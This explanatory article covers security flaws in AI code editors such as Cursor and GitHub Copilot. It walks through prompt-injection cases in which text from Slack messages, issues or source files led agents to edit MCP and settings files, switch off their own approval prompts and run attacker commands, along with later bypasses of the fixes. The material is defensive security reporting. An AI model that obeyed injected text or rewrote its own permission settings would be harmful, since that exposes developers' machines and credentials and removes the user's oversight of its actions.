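# Security incidents in AI code editors such as Cursor, and what they show about agent permissions

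## AI code editors, their agents and how untrusted text reaches them

An AI code editor is a program for writing software that includes a coding agent, a language model that can read and write files, run commands and call other tools. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on the project until the model signals that the task is complete. The agent usually has the same rights on the machine as the developer who started it. Since 2025, security researchers have reported dozens of flaws in these editors, and a few real attacks and accidents have affected users. The recurring issue in these incidents is permissions, meaning what the agent could do on the machine and whether anything outside the model limited it.

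Cursor is among the best known of these editors. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup founded in 2022, released it in 2023 as a fork of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor. A fork is a separate product that starts from a copy of another program's source code, so Cursor inherited VS Code's extensions, settings files and practice of reading some settings from the project folder. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, announced in April 2026 that it had the right to buy the company, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The purchase took effect on August 14, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cursor has relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell rival coding agents, so the model and the permission check often come from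 different companies.

Usage figures are rough. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put Cursor above one million daily active users in May 2026. A weaker source, AIxploria's *SpaceX Buys Cursor for $60 Billion*, reports 4.7 million paid subscribers for GitHub Copilot, the assistant that runs inside VS Code, and 3 million weekly users for OpenAI's Codex. It also cites spending data from the payments company Ramp, in which Cursor's share of the market for AI coding tools fell from 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026. The tools can't be ranked by these user counts, which mix daily users, weekly users and subscribers, but they clearly have millions of users between them.

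Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Zed are editors of the same type, with agents that edit files and run terminal commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run in a terminal without an editor, but they use much the same loop.

### From a request to a running command

When a developer asks the agent to fix a failing login test, the editor first assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. Cursor combines standing instructions, including the project's own rules, with a set of tools and the model the user picked. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same stage at OpenAI in more detail. Codex adds a description of the tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The message about permissions only informs the model, so other code has to enforce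 those permissions.

The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. Cursor's *Tool Calling* explains that a tool call is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the file-reading tool and the path of the login test. The model never opens a file or starts a process itself. The editor reads the tool call and carries out the action, so it can block the action before it happens.

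Whether the agent needs approval depends on the action. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent may read and search files without approval. It may also change files in the workspace, the project folder open in the editor, and the changes are saved to disk immediately. Edits to configuration files need the user's consent. Terminal commands follow a setting that the user or the employer chooses, and Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three. In Allowlist mode, the agent runs the commands on a list without asking. In Run Everything mode, it runs every command without asking. In Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, commands on the list run immediately, and other commands run in a sandbox if they can work there. Anything left over goes to a classifier, a second, smaller model that judges whether the call looks safe. If the classifier blocks the call and the agent persists, the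 user sees an approval prompt. Modes in which the agent runs commands without asking each time are generally called auto-run. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow unsafe calls or block safe ones, and describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

If the command that runs the tests passes the check, the editor starts it as a process under the developer's account. The operating system gives that process all the account's permissions unless a sandbox restricts it, and has no record that a model wrote the command.

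The output then goes back into the prompt. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a request for a project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. Codex fetches the file and adds its text to the next prompt, along with the user's request. The model runs again and may request another file, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message for the user. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. By the end, most of the text given to the model may have come from files and programs, with only a sentence or two from the user.

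### What the account holds

A developer's account is an unusually valuable target for attackers. It holds source code, often for several projects besides the one open in the editor. It also commonly holds SSH keys, which let their holder log in to servers or push code to a shared repository, and the settings of cloud command-line tools, including tokens that give access to the employer's cloud account. Database passwords tend to be in configuration files inside the project. Some developers also keep deployment keys or production credentials within reach. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns against this. According to the cheat sheet, an agent under an attacker's influence can do as much damage as a compromised workstation.

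The damage can spread beyond that machine. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* notes that exposed credentials can give access to other systems. Agents can often read these credentials easily. By default, Cursor lets its agent read files outside the workspace without asking, and it added a mode that asks first only on October 1, 2026.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model follows as if the user had written it. The attacker needs only a way to place text where the agent will read it, not a password or access to the developer's machine. If that text leads the agent to run a command the attacker chose, the attacker has achieved remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's computer from outside it.

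The project itself has the most places to put such text. Developers often clone public repositories, and a README, a code comment, an error message or a software library's release notes can all contain instructions. GitHub warns that users can also hide messages in the issues (bug reports and requests) they assign to its cloud agent, or in comments they leave for it. OWASP describes how an ordinary request can expose an agent to such text, as when a developer asks it to fix a numbered issue and it reads what a stranger wrote there.

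Rule files are plain-text files in a project that tell the agent how to behave there, such as which coding style to use. The editor is designed to load them as instructions and does so again in later sessions, so an attacker who gets a change to a rule file accepted influences every later request in that project. A poisoned web page, by contrast, works only when the agent visits it.

Text from web pages reaches the agent when it searches for documentation or opens a link. The remaining route is through MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A server might fetch tickets from a task tracker or rows from a database. Even a server that is not malicious can return text that an outsider typed into the tracker. A malicious server can also use its tool descriptions, which go into the prompt and which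 the server's owner can change after the user has approved the connection.

The model can't simply ignore instructions from the wrong source, partly because of how it receives text. Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, told The Stack that VS Code keeps tool output, user prompts and system messages properly separate when it sends them, but the server then combines them into a single text for the model. That text still contains labels, which Bolin describes as roles that indicate how much weight a piece of content should have, with the system's instructions above the user's. But the model learned in training how to weigh content by role, and no separate mechanism stops a low-priority sentence from affecting the output.

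Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it has to interpret a document to be useful.

Malicious instructions are hard to recognise because legitimate project files are also full of instructions. An agent should act on a README that says to install a library before running the tests. Whether an instruction is help or an attack depends on who wrote it and why, which the text may not reveal. Model makers train their models to resist suspicious instructions, and this lowers the success rate of attacks. But the models don't always resist, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI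 agents* states that instructions to the model guide its behaviour but "aren't enforcement".

### Five controls outside the model

Editors therefore surround the model with checks that do not depend on its judgement, or at least not on its judgement alone.

Workspace Trust is the earliest safeguard, asking developers when they open a folder whether they trust it, before code from that folder can run. If a folder isn't trusted, VS Code uses a restricted mode that turns off automatic tasks, debugging, risky project settings and the agent. Trusting the folder permits many things at once, including MCP servers configured in the project's own files. Cursor inherited Workspace Trust but leaves it off by default.

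The approval prompt is the dialog where the user allows or refuses an action the agent proposes. It helps only if it shows what will really happen and the user reads it. VS Code warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a request after a long run of harmless ones.

An allowlist reduces the number of prompts by naming commands that the agent may run without approval. Matching commands against the list is difficult because the editor has to infer what a command will do from its text, and command languages offer many ways to embed one instruction in another or change what a familiar program does. VS Code describes its own parsing as best-effort and warns that matching a rule does not prove a command is safe.

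An agent may not change protected files without approval, even inside the workspace. This restriction matters because some files contain commands that another program will run later. For example, the version-control program Git automatically runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, so an agent that can write a hook can get a command run without asking to run it. Cursor protects hooks, editor settings and its own configuration. The check has to identify the file that would actually change, because a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another path) can make a harmless-looking name lead to a protected file. VS Code's protection has a further gap, which Microsoft acknowledges. It covers supported edits, but a terminal command may change the same file.

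A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. The restriction applies even if the model has followed an injected instruction and the user has approved the command. On a Mac, Cursor uses Apple's Seatbelt, which also restricts any processes the command starts. By default, Cursor's sandbox allows network access only to a list of common package and tool sites, whereas turning on VS Code's sandbox does not by itself block outbound traffic. Some of the agent's tools may also fall outside the sandbox. VS Code's built-in reading and editing tools run outside the process sandbox, and Codex does not sandbox the tools that MCP servers provide.

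### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Both ideas behind these controls are much older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the first in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its present task. They proposed this mainly to limit the harm from accidents and errors, and it limits the harm from attacks in the same way. An agent fixing a login test needs the project folder and the test program, but not the developer's cloud tokens. If it cannot reach the tokens, no injected text can make it send them anywhere.

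The second idea is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to touch those records gave the compiler their file name as the place to put its debugging output, and the compiler overwrote them. Every permission check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there.

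A coding agent closely fits the description of a confused deputy, and it is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads might confuse it. OWASP uses the same term for agents that automatically review proposed code changes, which read text from strangers while holding an organisation's secrets. Least privilege is attractive here because it takes away some of the rights a confused agent could misuse, even if no one can yet prevent the confusion.

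### Reading a CVE and a CVSS score

A CVE is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. CVE-2026-39313, for example, refers to a flaw in a framework for MCP servers. The flaw let outsiders take a server offline. CVEs let everyone discuss the same flaw and check which version fixes it. A missing CVE is weak evidence of safety, because vendors sometimes consider a reported behaviour intended and don't request one.

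CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. In version 3.1, the base score combines how much an attacker could read, alter or disrupt with how easy the attack is. A flaw that gives an attacker full power to do all three, but only within one security boundary, gets about 5.9 points for harm. A network attack that needs no login, special conditions or action by the victim adds about 3.9 points for ease, or about 2.8 if the victim must take some step, such as opening a project. The totals, rounded up, are 9.8 and 8.8. The 8.8 rises to 9.6 if the attack also crosses a security boundary, as a sandbox escape may.

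Small differences between scores therefore often reflect judgements about what counts as an action by the victim or as a security boundary, and two organisations may score the same flaw differently. The basic score also leaves out whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack, so a flaw can be rated critical even if a researcher has only demonstrated it and nobody was harmed. An incident in which an agent mistakenly deletes a company's database may get no CVE.

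## Agents that could rewrite their own settings

Some files in a project folder contain editor settings. These settings specify which programs to start, which features are on and, in some editors, which agent actions need approval. Between May and July 2025, several researchers found that the agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot could write such files without asking for approval. An injected instruction could therefore cause a command to run on the developer's machine without the agent ever asking for permission to run it.

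### CurXecute

The best-documented case is CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), which Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported to Cursor on July 7, 2025. It concerns `mcp.json`, the file where Cursor lists its MCP servers. An entry in that list can contain a command, because starting a local server means running a program.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the demonstration, in which a user connected Cursor to Slack through an ordinary MCP server and asked the agent to summarise some messages. One message contained an injected instruction from an outsider, who needed only the ability to post in a public channel. The agent followed the instruction and added an entry to `mcp.json`, and Cursor immediately ran the command in that entry. The command only created an empty file, but it ran with the developer's full rights.

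Cursor showed the user the change as a suggestion to accept or reject. By then it had already saved the file and started the command, so rejecting the suggestion made no difference.

According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), an entry in the public CVE list, Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing dotfile but not before it created a new one. (A dotfile is a file whose name starts with a dot, as settings files often do, and the rule evidently also covered files in folders named that way.) Projects were therefore exposed if they did not yet have a `.cursor/mcp.json`. Abu writes about the copy of the file in the user's home folder and blames two other design choices: saving edits before approval and starting new entries automatically.

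This difference affects the fix. Asking the user before the agent creates a file closes the gap described in MITRE's entry. But if the editor still starts whatever `mcp.json` names, security depends entirely on that check working every time, and it failed again within three months.

According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, the flaw is dangerous if an attacker chains it with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since any connected service that carries strangers' text can supply the injection. Aim sells runtime protection for agents, so its broader claim that such flaws will keep resurfacing deserves some caution, but the demonstration doesn't depend on that claim, and Cursor acknowledged the flaw.

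Cursor's developers merged a patch within a day, but users did not get it until version 1.3 came out three weeks later, on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2025). MITRE lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum for anyone checking an old installation.

The same gap existed for the editor's own settings files, such as `.vscode/settings.json`. It is recorded separately as CVE-2025-54130 in MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025). Settings files can be dangerous even though they look safer than a list of commands, because some settings hold the path of a helper program, such as the one that checks PHP code for errors. A later report by The Hacker News (2025) explains that an agent that changes the path also changes which program the editor runs.

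CurXecute scored 8.6 on the CVSS scale (or 8.5 according to Tenable, a security company), and a very similar flaw scored 7.5. The two flaws' ratings differ only on whether the attack crosses a security boundary, so the gap is weak evidence of which was worse in practice.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them about fourteen hours after the entries appeared. This supports treating both as researchers' demonstrations at the time of disclosure, but it doesn't rule out later attacks on people who never updated.

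### The same file under another spelling

After the summer repairs, Cursor asked for confirmation before the agent touched certain sensitive files, and it recognised those files by name. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the security company Lakera, found that the comparison was case-sensitive. This pair of names shows the problem:

- `.cursor/mcp.json`
- `.cUrSoR/mcp.json`

The check compared names letter by letter, so it treated two names that differed only in case as different files. The first was on its list, so it asked the user. The second was not, so it treated the path as an ordinary new file and let the agent write it. But Windows and macOS ignore case by default, so on most developers' machines both names lead to the same file. The operating system wrote the protected file, and Cursor then loaded it.

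This flaw, CVE-2025-59944, affected versions up to 1.6.23 and had a severity score of 8.1, according to MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025). Again, there was no recorded exploitation. Lakera adds that a redundant element in the path had the same effect, regardless of capitalization. Version 1.7 fixed both problems by converting each path to a standard form and ignoring case in the comparison.

Lakera concludes that guardrails need to understand intent, since a check on file names will always miss something. Its criticism of file-name checks is fair, but the remedy is doubtful, because if another language model judges the intent, an attacker can try to mislead that model too. Cursor's original check failed because it compared the spelling of file names, while the operating system can treat different spellings as the same file. The fix Cursor shipped checks which file a write will actually change,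 which ordinary code can determine reliably.

A month later, the distinction between new and existing files led to another vulnerability. Cursor lets a developer use a file called `.cursorignore` to list files that the agent may not read. GCVE's *Cursor* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability database, describes CVE-2025-64110, in which an agent under an attacker's influence could create a new ignore file that cancelled the existing ones. The agent could then read the files they had protected. This flaw exposed secrets rather than allowing code execution, and version 2.0 fixed it. The underlying error was the same as in July, because the agent couldn't edit a restriction but could add a file that overrode it.

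### Copilot's approval switch

In the Cursor cases, the agent wrote a settings file that caused the editor to run a program. Copilot's agent could directly turn off its own approval prompts.

VS Code has a setting that approves every tool call automatically. In mid-2025, a project's settings file could contain it, and the Copilot agent could write to that file without approval. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this to Microsoft on June 29, 2025, and describes it in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. Text he injected into a source file made the agent change the setting. The change took effect immediately, and the agent could then use its normal terminal tool without approval. The setting was experimental, but the standard release included it, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger first made the agent open the calculator, a conventional harmless proof,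 and then showed that it could download malware and connect the machine to a remote control server.

At least two other people, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk, also found the flaw. Several people found it within a few weeks, which suggests that it was easy to find and that attackers could have found it too.

A GitHub researcher had reached a similar result. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how a GitHub issue led the agent to change the user's personal settings, outside the project folder, so that the editor restarted an MCP server with a different command. That command opened the calculator before the researcher could review the edit. VS Code offered the choice to keep or undo the change, but the edited file was already on disk, so "keep" did nothing.

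GitHub says it deliberately saves edits immediately because the agent works through several files step by step. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* notes that tests run on the changed files, so an agent that has corrected a login function can't check whether the test now passes until the correction is saved to disk. Microsoft therefore kept immediate saving but made exceptions for files where a premature save does damage.

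Rehberger reports that the August 2025 security updates fixed the flaw he found. GitHub says that VS Code stopped letting the agent edit files outside the workspace. Then, on September 11, Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) announced that the agent would ask before editing sensitive files. By default, these were dotfiles, common system folders and anything outside the workspace.

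The same release addressed users who had turned on automatic approval themselves. Microsoft had observed that many did so without thinking hard about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed another feature required it. Microsoft added what the release notes call a "deservedly scary-looking warning", gave the setting a clearer name, and deliberately did not carry over old choices, so everyone who wanted automatic approval had to turn it on again.

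Rehberger demonstrated this flaw in VS Code, but GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it, as CVE-2025-53773, under Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate Microsoft program, so a company that checks its installed software against such entries could easily miss the flaw in VS Code.

The fix didn't last long either. On November 27 Marzouk posted that he had bypassed it and that Microsoft had fixed the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. The claim is his own, reproduced by the vulnerability-tracking site Intruder, but it fits with other evidence. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) dates the new CVE to November 20 and classes it as improper access control, and The Hacker News describes the method. The agent wrote to a workspace file, which VS Code uses when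 a developer opens several folders as one project, and which can override settings for those folders. The file's name ends in `.code-workspace` and need not begin with a dot, so a rule about dotfiles doesn't catch it. Cursor, which shares VS Code's origins, had the same problem, tracked as CVE-2025-61590.

### Why lists of protected files fail

Vendors mostly responded to these flaws by listing files that need approval. Each of the repairs above blocked a working attack, but the list has to include every file whose contents some program will act on, and the editor's makers don't control all of those programs. Embrace The Red raises the case of a developer who runs two agents in one project. Each may keep its allowlist and MCP servers in the project folder, and if the first agent can write the second agent's settings, it can loosen the second agent's restrictions. To prevent this, an editor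 has to protect its competitors' configuration files as well as its own. The Hacker News also counts Roo Code and Zed among the tools with a settings-file flaw of this kind, while the maker of Claude Code answered the report with a security warning.

Lists of protected files are growing as a result. The defaults in *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, require approval for all JSON files in the `.vscode` folder, everything in Git's own folder, workspace files, several kinds of build file, and `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's libraries. The rules apply in order and the last matching pattern takes effect, so a broad permission that a user adds at the end can cancel a narrow protection earlier in the list.

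Even a complete list of protected files doesn't reliably stop a terminal command from changing one of them. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a further check for file writes in terminal commands. It warns that the check's detection is limited and that obfuscated commands can evade it. The "Allow all" permission level skips the prompt for sensitive files.

These cases support a stronger rule, that an agent should have no way to write the files that define its own permissions. The simplest approach is to store permissions outside the project and ignore any found inside it. VS Code partly does this. When a Copilot user chooses to always allow a command or website, the editor stores that choice in the user's personal settings, and it doesn't copy the corresponding workspace settings to the process that runs the agent. Employers can go further and set permission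 levels by policy.

Personal settings are files in the developer's account, so a command that runs with the developer's rights can normally change them. Only the operating system can prevent this, through a sandbox where the settings are read-only, but some sandboxes have left hook settings writable from inside.

CurXecute also depended on the editor starting a program when a file changed. GitHub listed among its 2025 improvements a dialog that the user must accept before an MCP server starts. But according to VS Code's current guide, servers configured in a trusted project can start without that dialog, so protection in those projects depends heavily on requiring approval before the agent writes the configuration file.

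### When developers want the agent to edit configuration

The obvious objection is that developers use agents to avoid tedious work like configuration. Someone who asks an agent to set up a new project expects it to add libraries, write a build file, define a test task and perhaps connect an MCP server. If the agent refuses, it will give the developer the text to paste, and a developer who pastes it unread is no safer than before.

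Rehberger would prefer that a human approve every file change before the agent makes it. That would have stopped all the attacks above if the human read each change. It would also mean an approval prompt for nearly every step of ordinary work, and Microsoft's experience with automatic approval suggests that many users would turn the prompts off. GitHub likewise considers tool calls in general too numerous to approve one by one.

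The objection is much weaker against the narrow rule than against a long list of protected files. Hardly any programming task requires an agent to change its own approval settings, so a flat prohibition would block almost no useful work. A user who wants fewer prompts can change the setting themselves in a few seconds, and if an agent proposes the change while reading a stranger's bug report, the user has good reason to refuse.

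Files that make the editor run commands, such as a list of MCP servers or automatic tasks, are a harder case because developers have legitimate reasons to let an agent write them. These files change rarely compared with source code, so a prompt each time is probably tolerable if the prompt appears before the editor saves the file and shows the command that will run.

Build files are hard to protect because agents edit them constantly. If every new library in `package.json` triggered a prompt, people would soon approve the prompts without reading them. But the same file can also define what the project's test command does. If a developer has put that command on the allowlist, an agent can change what it runs by rewriting the definition, because the developer approved only the command's name. Protecting the file would be too disruptive for many teams, so a sandbox has to restrict the command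 when it runs.

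## Repositories that ran code before the user had trusted them

The previous section described how settings files become dangerous when an agent can write to them. These files can also come with a project. A developer who clones a repository (copies it to their own machine) also gets any settings its author included. If the editor acts on those settings as it opens the folder, a stranger's command can run before the developer has read any of the code. No language model is involved, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent this.

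Researchers published demonstrations of four flaws of this kind in Cursor between September 2025 and August 2026. There are no known attacks on real users. The flaws differ in which file Cursor acted on and whether it asked the developer anything first.

### Tasks that started when a folder opened

VS Code lets a project define tasks, such as compiling the code, in a file called `.vscode/tasks.json`. A task can start automatically when someone opens the folder, which is convenient for a team working on its own project. Workspace Trust is meant to prevent these automatic starts in unfamiliar projects.

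Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default, so it doesn't ask developers whether they trust a folder when they open it. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 10, 2025) described how an automatic task in a cloned repository ran with the developer's permissions as soon as they opened the folder.

Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* had already demonstrated a similar attack using the PHP helper setting mentioned earlier. The repository came with the path already changed, so no agent had to change it, and the attacker's program ran as soon as the developer viewed a PHP file. Imperva then found that someone had reported the same issue on GitHub in November 2023, almost two years before Oasis published. The maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could turn it on.

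Oasis got much the same answer. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, promised guidance on how to enable the feature, but Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) found no mention of changing the default. Oasis also suggested turning off only automatic tasks, which stops this attack without putting the whole editor into restricted mode.

### A server that the command-line tool started

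Cursor also offers its agent as a command-line tool, the Cursor CLI. CVE-2025-64109 affected the beta version and involved `.cursor/mcp.json`, the same list of MCP servers as in CurXecute. Here the entry came with the repository, so nobody had to trick an agent into adding it. According to *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the CLI started the listed server as soon as the developer opened the project, without any warning.

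The flaw had a severity score of 8.8. Cursor fixed it in a build dated September 17, 2025, a week after Oasis published its finding. The public entry for the flaw was published on November 5.

Cursor fixed the flaw in its CLI but left the editor's automatic tasks controlled by a setting, although both let a file in a hostile repository run an attacker's command when the developer opened the folder. Cursor's documentation may explain the difference. That autumn, Cursor stated that users must explicitly approve every MCP connection, so the CLI's behavior contradicted the documentation, while the editor's automatic tasks worked as documented.

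### A program called git.exe

Editors regularly run Git in the background, for example to find the top folder of a project. On Windows, this can go wrong if the editor calls "git" without the program's full path, because Windows may look in the current folder before the places where software is normally installed.

Mindgard, an AI security company, found that Cursor for Windows would run a file named `git.exe` from the top folder of a project. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a demonstration using the Windows calculator, renamed `git.exe`. Cursor opened the calculator while loading the project and kept opening more calculator windows while the project stayed open, without ever prompting the user.

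Cursor seems to have introduced this flaw itself. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told The Hacker News that VS Code does not behave this way. He thought Cursor probably left the search to Windows, though his company had not verified that. This type of error was well known. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores Git passwords, had the same flaw (CVE-2020-26233), which a researcher also demonstrated with a renamed calculator. The usual fix is to call Git by its full path and never search the project folder.

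The report took months to get a substantive answer:

- **December 15, 2025:** Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it by email.
- **January 15, 2026:** Cursor's head of security replies that an automated invitation had failed. He invites Mindgard to the company's private programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports, and Mindgard submits the report there.
- **January 16:** The report comes back closed as "informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report.
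- **January 20:** HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details.
- **February 16 to April 1:** Mindgard asks for an update three times and also writes to the head of security. Cursor does not answer.
- **June 1:** Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish.
- **July 14:** Mindgard publishes the full details.
- **July 15:** Cursor responds on its public forum.
- **July 17:** The flaw gets a public identifier, CVE-2026-63093.
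- **August:** Cursor announces a fix.

Accounts conflict on whether Cursor had already shipped a fix on July 13, the day before publication, but the evidence is against it. Cursor's first public response, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, named no fixed release and did not say the behaviour would change, which would be strange if the company had repaired the flaw two days earlier. The Hacker News asked Cursor which release contained a fix and got no answer to that question.

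In August, Cursor updated the same post to announce a fix. The editor now finds Git's location itself, runs Git by its full path and rejects any copy inside the project folder. Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25, the earliest version it says is safe, or a later one. The newest version Mindgard tested was 3.2.16, on April 30, so Cursor could have made an unannounced change between those versions.

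The August update covers only the editor's operations and does not mention the CLI, where Cymulate, another security company, had reported a flaw of the same type. According to The Hacker News, Cursor closed that report after eight days, saying that findings which require a malicious program in the folder "lack an attack vector".

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, assigned the CVE for Mindgard's finding without a request from Cursor. Its *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) lists only version 3.2.16 as affected because that was the version Mindgard had tested, so anyone checking for the flaw should look for any version older than 3.13.25. CISA's assessment, attached to the same entry, lists a proof of concept but no attacks.

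### Setup commands that ran ahead of the question

The fourth flaw involved worktrees, which are extra copies of a repository's files where an agent can work without disturbing the developer's own copy. A new worktree has no compiled code, so Cursor runs setup commands to prepare it. A user's forum post, *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, shows that the project stores these commands in `.cursor/worktrees.json`.

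Unlike the editor, the Cursor CLI now asks whether the user trusts a new folder. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found that when a developer started the agent in a worktree, the CLI ran the setup commands before asking, so refusing to trust the folder did not stop the commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, they ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched it on.

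Manifold reported the flaw on July 20, 2026, six days after Mindgard's publication. Cursor responded much faster this time, releasing a build on July 23 that moved the setup commands behind the trust prompt. On July 29, it closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. Manifold published its findings on August 10 and says the commands still run outside the sandbox once the user has trusted the folder.

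Manifold says Cursor closed the report because an attack requires the user to clone or open a hostile repository, and because Manifold had not shown a bypass of Workspace Trust. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, since Cursor would not have needed to move the commands if they had already been waiting for the user's answer. Infosecurity Magazine asked Cursor for comment but had no reply when it published, so Cursor's reasons are known only through Manifold.

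Because of the label, Cursor also issued no advisory and left the build out of its July changelog, so people who used worktrees with an older CLI had no official notice that they needed to update. The earliest safe build is 2026.07.23-e383d2b.

Cursor released the worktree feature five months after fixing CVE-2025-64109, and made the same mistake with a different file in the same folder. It had fixed how the CLI handled one configuration file, but evidently had no general rule against running anything from a repository before the user trusted it.

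### Who decides that a repository is safe

Under what Cursor calls shared responsibility, customers choose which repositories, MCP servers and other outside content to bring into the editor, and Cursor supplies controls to manage the risk. Its bug bounty, which pays researchers for findings, generally excludes reports that depend on malicious content already being present. Cursor also considered the practical risk from the `git.exe` flaw small, because it affected only Windows and required a file with exactly that name. It accepted blame for not answering Mindgard.

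Developers often clone a project to run it, and a hostile project can attack them as soon as they install its libraries or start its tests. An editor can't make such a project safe. Running part of the code a minute earlier adds little danger for someone who was about to run it anyway.

But developers also open plenty of code they don't intend to run. Mindgard's reply to Cursor, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, mentions reviewing proposed changes, investigating bug reports and assessing other people's software. In these cases, developers read the code to find out whether they can trust it, and they expect to be able to open a folder and look at the files without running them. Manifold similarly says that cloning repositories is what the product is for. It adds that Cursor had treated CVE-2025-64109 as a vulnerability, even though that flaw also required the victim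 to open a hostile repository.

The severity scores support the researchers here. VulnCheck scored the `git.exe` flaw 8.8, which already accounts for the victim having to do something. The condition Cursor cites therefore makes the flaw somewhat less severe by the usual standard, but its score is still near the top of the scale.

Mindgard argues that responsibility can pass to the user only if the software shows them that there is a decision to make. This seems right, and it is the main weakness in Cursor's position. By default, the editor doesn't ask whether the user trusts a folder, so a developer who opens one has no reason to think they have agreed to run anything.

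### The default and its costs

Cursor's current documentation still describes Workspace Trust as "disabled by default", as it did in October 2025. Cursor's stated reason is still that restricted mode breaks the AI features, and it recommends using a basic text editor for repositories the user does not trust.

That advice is sound for code that a developer already suspects, but much less useful for an ordinary-looking repository, which the developer would have to judge before reading. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, a guide for companies, recommends enforcing Workspace Trust through device-management software, which applies settings to every employee's computer. But it advises using restricted mode for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos".

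Cursor has a reasonable worry about turning Workspace Trust on for everyone. A developer who opened a new project would have to choose between trusting it and working without the agent. Most people open Cursor for the agent, so many would probably click "trust" without looking. Some already find the question annoying. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user who works across many folders asks for a way to trust all of them automatically.

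Trusting a folder can also permit more than people realise. Datadog Security Labs found that in two other coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, code from a repository could run after the user had accepted the project but before they had typed a first request. Codex started a server from the project's MCP configuration. In Claude Code, a project setting changed where the program looked for Git, so its background checks ran a file from the repository. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval for a command.

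Even restricted mode works only if the editor checks it before running anything. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* explains that this mode limits or disables extensions that have not declared support for it. Cursor searched for Git while loading the project, and Mindgard pointed out that Cursor had never publicly shown that restricted mode would stop the search. Mindgard had not tested this either. Cymulate had found that GitHub's Copilot CLI ran a planted `git.exe` before its trust prompt appeared, which gave reason to doubt that restricted mode would help. The August fix makes the question less urgent for this flaw in the editor, but it would matter again if a future flaw ran code during loading.

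The strongest argument against Cursor's default is that other editors chose differently. VS Code has Workspace Trust on by default, and Zed made restricted mode the default for new projects in December 2025. Until the user trusts a project, Zed ignores its settings file and does not start the MCP servers or language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor) configured there, but the user can still open the folder and read the code.

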